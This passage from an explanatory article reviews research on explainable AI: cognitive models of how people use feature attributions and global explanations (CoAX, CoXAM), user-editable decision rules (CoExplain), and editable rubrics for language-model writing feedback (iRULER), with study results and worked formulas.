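| Input | Attribution | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Vinegar taint | 4 towards Type 1 | 4 |
| pH | 3 towards Type 1 | 3 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1 towards Type 1 | 1 |
| Alcohol | 5 towards Type 2 | 0 |
| Sulphates | 2 towards Type 2 | 0 |

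Someone who sees the attributions can add them up and get 8 against 7, which narrowly favours Type 1. Someone who sees only the importance scores can't do this. To them, alcohol, the strongest single input, appears not to matter, because the version in this study replaced negative scores with zero instead of just removing the minus sign.

CoAX turns each strategy into a small program. The strategies that rely on past cases use a memory in which each case counts for less as it gets older or less similar to the new one:

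weight of a past case = e^(−α × difference from the new case) ÷ √(time since the person saw it)

The setting α controls how quickly the weight falls as cases become less alike. Suppose a new wine is equally similar to a Type 1 wine from 4 steps ago and a Type 2 wine from 16 steps ago. The two remembered wines have weights in the ratio ½ to ¼, so the simulated person answers "Type 1" two times out of three. Cases that fade below a threshold drop out of memory. The adding-up strategy needs no memory when the attributions are visible. CoAX converts the total into a probability, so mistakes are more likely when the sums are close. At a sensitivity of 1, the lead of 8 to 7 gives a 73% chance of answering "Type 1".

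The researchers then tested 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. Each person worked on one of three datasets with one kind of explanation or none. In each of two sessions, they practised on 10 cases and then predicted the AI's output with and without the explanation in view. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| What people saw | Income | Forest type | Wine |
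|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance scores | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| No explanation at any point | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Attributions helped on all three datasets, while importance scores helped significantly only on income. However, anyone who adds up the attributions can usually tell what the AI predicted. When the researchers hid them, accuracy on forest type fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, slightly below that of people who had never seen an explanation. The paper describes lasting learning as a general trend, but in its detailed tests the only significant lasting gain was for importance scores on wine.

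Bin Rawshan and Lim's team compared CoAX with three machine-learning stand-ins for a human: a decision tree, a neural network and a method that copies the answers to the most similar cases. CoAX matched individual people's answers more closely under all three conditions. Results were mixed on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for having more adjustable settings. Lower scores are better, and CoAX was slightly ahead with no explanation (26.0 against 26.7 for the best stand-in) and with importance scores (25.8 against 27.0). With attributions it scored 25.7, clearly worse than the neural network's 21.3 and the similar-cases method's 22.3, although the paper marks CoAX as the best fit there too. Some of CoAX's closer match may therefore come from its flexibility. Its advantage is that a researcher can see which strategy it used.

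When people saw importance scores, the strategy of ignoring the explanation best fitted 22–35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. This is inferred from people's answers, but it fits what one student said in the first study. He had used the scores a lot, then gave up because "sometimes it was wrong anyway". The people who added up the scores did best, so a designer could teach that strategy, or show signed attributions, which seem to prompt it without teaching.

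Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated people, and they treat the results as hypotheses to test with real users. One result suggests that extra inputs make an AI harder to predict when people see no explanation, but easier when they see attributions. CoAX covers only forward simulation by students and online workers, with five inputs and two possible labels. Experts, or people deciding whether to rely on an AI, may reason differently.

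### CoXAM: rules against weights

CoAX deals with explanations of single predictions, while a companion model, CoXAM, deals with explanations of an AI's overall behaviour. The latter can be decision-tree rules or the weights of a linear model. Earlier studies had conflicting findings about which is easier to use. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) collected seven reasoning strategies from 24 students and then tested 340 people online.

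Neither rules nor weights worked better overall. On mushroom data, when people could see the explanation, they predicted the AI's output correctly 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. On wine data, when they had to work from memory, they did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Rules were also harder to remember. Hiding them cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points on mushrooms and 11 on wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. The team suggests that rules suited the mushroom data because its patterns were less linear, but the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, and two datasets are too few to separate these causes.

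People found it harder to change one input so that the AI's prediction would flip. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. CoXAM's simulations suggest that people with rules often repeated a change they had made before, which was quick but the least accurate strategy.

COGAM treated the effort of reading a chart as a cost, and CoXAM does something similar with time. It chooses the strategy with the highest value:

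value = chance of being right − cost per second × seconds needed

A simulated person might have a 73% chance of being right in 11 seconds with weights, and a 71% chance in 9 seconds with rules. If each second subtracts 0.02 from the score, weights score 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51 and rules score 0.71 − 0.18 = 0.53, so the simulated person uses the rules even though they are slightly less accurate. CoXAM made this kind of choice on the wine data when both formats were available. It fitted people's predictions better than the stand-ins did, except that a plain decision tree had a better BIC for people who used rules on the mushroom data (47.1 against 52.5).

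### Editable XAI: changing the AI through its explanation

A user who understands an AI's explanation may still disagree with it, but most explanations can't be edited. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose letting users rewrite the rules and having the AI change accordingly. They call the goal "bidirectional alignment": the model comes to fit the user's knowledge, and the user comes to understand the model. Lim's team uses "alignment" here to mean agreement between a person and a model about how to make a particular kind of decision, which is narrower than the usual AI safety sense of whether an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

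In a first study, 14 students wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over the more accurate rules they were given as a guide. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". They also had trouble choosing thresholds, such as what counts as high blood pressure, and wanted help that wouldn't change the rest of their rules.

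The team's system, CoExplain, works in three steps:

1. **Read.** CoExplain trains a decision tree to copy the predictions of a neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units. This is called distillation. In the later study, the trees agreed with the networks about 97% of the time.
2. **Write.** The user edits the tree or writes a new one, and CoExplain turns it into a neural network with matching connections.
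3. **Enhance.** CoExplain retrains that network on data, distils it into a new tree, and shows the result beside the user's version. The user can accept all of it or only parts.

The second step makes the third possible, because training works by making many small adjustments, which a network allows and an ordinary tree doesn't. Each test in the tree becomes a pair of units, one for "yes" and one for "no", with outputs between 0 and 1. If a branch requires two tests, p and q, the network combines them with this formula:

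p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

Suppose a rule predicts a high price if a house has a large living area and a high grade. A house that clearly passes both tests scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and one that passes only one scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A house fairly close to both thresholds might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, which gives 0.7. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the sum is −0.1, which the formula raises to 0. When several branches lead to the same label, the network adds their scores and caps the total at 1.

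Users can ask for two kinds of enhancement. The cautious kind adjusts only the thresholds, and users can lock any they want to keep. The other can also add, remove or rearrange tests, using spare units that start with no effect. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how bad the current model is, with three parts:

loss = data error + λ_b × behaviour penalty + λ_t × structure penalty

The data error measures wrong predictions on the training data. The behaviour penalty grows when the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. The structure penalty concerns the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Training cannot use that count directly, so the network learns to estimate it. As printed, the formula penalises errors in the estimate, but the paper doesn't fully explain how this keeps the number of edits small.

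Users set the two λ values with sliders. Suppose one candidate has a data error of 0.50 and a behaviour penalty of 0.10, and another has 0.40 and 0.30, with equal structure penalties. At λ_b = 0.2, the second has the lower loss (0.46 against 0.52), so the method selects the more accurate candidate. Raising λ_b to 1 gives the first the lower loss (0.60 against 0.70), which keeps the AI closer to the user's rules.

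### The 43-person study

Chen and Lim's team tested the system with 43 students. Fifteen could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. The researchers deliberately created a disagreement by training the AI on one part of the data and giving participants a guideline based on another. The table shows results when participants could see the explanation. Cohen's d, in brackets, is the difference from the read-only group divided by the typical spread between people, and 0.8 is conventionally a large effect.

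| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People predict the AI correctly: income | 77.1% | 87.5% (0.87) | 91.9% (1.32) |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% (2.01) | 87.6% (1.80) |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% (1.62) | 93.9% (1.62) |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% (0.80) | 75.7% (1.03) |
| Edits between the AI's rules and the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 (1.92) | 6.6 (1.39) |

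Both editing groups predicted the AI much better, and their AIs ended up closer to the guideline. The accuracy gain on the guideline's data is less certain because the interface had no significant overall effect on that measure. CoExplain also cut editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes (d = 2.33).

The students who edited had an easier AI to predict, though. The read-only group predicted a model that contradicted the guideline they had just learned, while the others predicted models they had changed to suit it. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. That may be part of the reason, and one participant said "I know the rule well because I created it". But the study cannot show how much people learned about the AI and how much their edits brought it closer to what they already thought.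 A test in which everyone predicts the same final model, but only some of them wrote its rules, would separate the two.

Editing also made the AI less accurate on the data it was originally trained for. Accuracy was 78.9% in the read-only group, 69.9% with CoExplain and 59.8% with manual editing. That loss is acceptable if the guideline describes the cases the AI will handle in future, but if the original data describes them better, the users' edits have made the AI worse.

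The main risk of letting people write the rules is that they may be confidently wrong, and a model that follows their mistaken rules may seem more trustworthy because it agrees with them. The experiment gave participants a guideline that was right for the target data, which real users may not have. CoExplain can correct some errors by retraining on data, but the penalties that preserve a user's knowledge also preserve their mistakes, and any correction depends on the quality of the data.

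People can also defer too much to the AI. Participants accepted about 90% of the suggested enhancements. One said he didn't insist on his own structure because "the AI will just give me a better one". Others objected when CoExplain dropped inputs they thought important. The high acceptance rate could mean that the suggestions were good or that people had stopped checking them, and the study included no deliberately bad suggestions to test this. Participants were mostly laypeople working with small trees of four or five inputs, so we don't yet know how doctors, for example, would edit a larger medical model.

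### iRULER: editable criteria for feedback on writing

Language models have no short list of inputs or compact tree to edit. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, instead let users edit the criteria by which a language model judges a piece of writing. The user writes a rubric, a table of criteria with a description of each level of quality, and gives each criterion a weight. The language model picks a level for each criterion, and iRULER combines them. In one example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and the text gets levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5:

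(25 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 3) ÷ 5 = 56 out of 100

The explanations reuse question types from Lim's doctoral work. A writer can ask why the text got a 2 for creativity, why not a 4, and how to reach a 4. For the last question, the language model suggests edits that the writer can accept or reject one by one. iRULER also helps guard against badly written criteria by giving the same kind of feedback on the rubric itself, using a "rubric-of-rubrics" that checks, for instance, whether the levels are distinct.

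Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the 56, but iRULER's explanations are harder to verify. Unlike with the Intelligibility Toolkit's answers, a language model writes them, and they may sound plausible without reflecting how the model chose the level.

In an experiment with 48 people, essays improved by 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with a read-only rubric and chat, and 16.2 with general comments and chat. The difference between iRULER and the read-only rubric was not significant on this score but was on a second one. The iRULER group also improved more when they later revised an essay without AI. In a separate experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch, and those with iRULER scored 86.3, compared with 79.7 and 78.4 for the other two groups.

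A language model did the scoring in both experiments, which could favour people who had followed a language model's advice. Two English tutors rated 96 of the essays without knowing which group had written them, and their total scores agreed closely with the rubric-based scores (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers used these ratings to check the scoring and did not report whether the tutors also preferred the iRULER group's essays.

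Participants did not feel significantly more in control with iRULER than with the other tools in either experiment. Six more people tried the whole cycle of writing a rubric, applying it and revising it. Some found that using a rubric quickly exposed its flaws, but one said that judging the rubric and the essay together felt like "my brain was splitting in two". A good rubric also cannot make up for information the language model lacks. Bai and colleagues note that checking whether an essay's claims are true would require outside sources.
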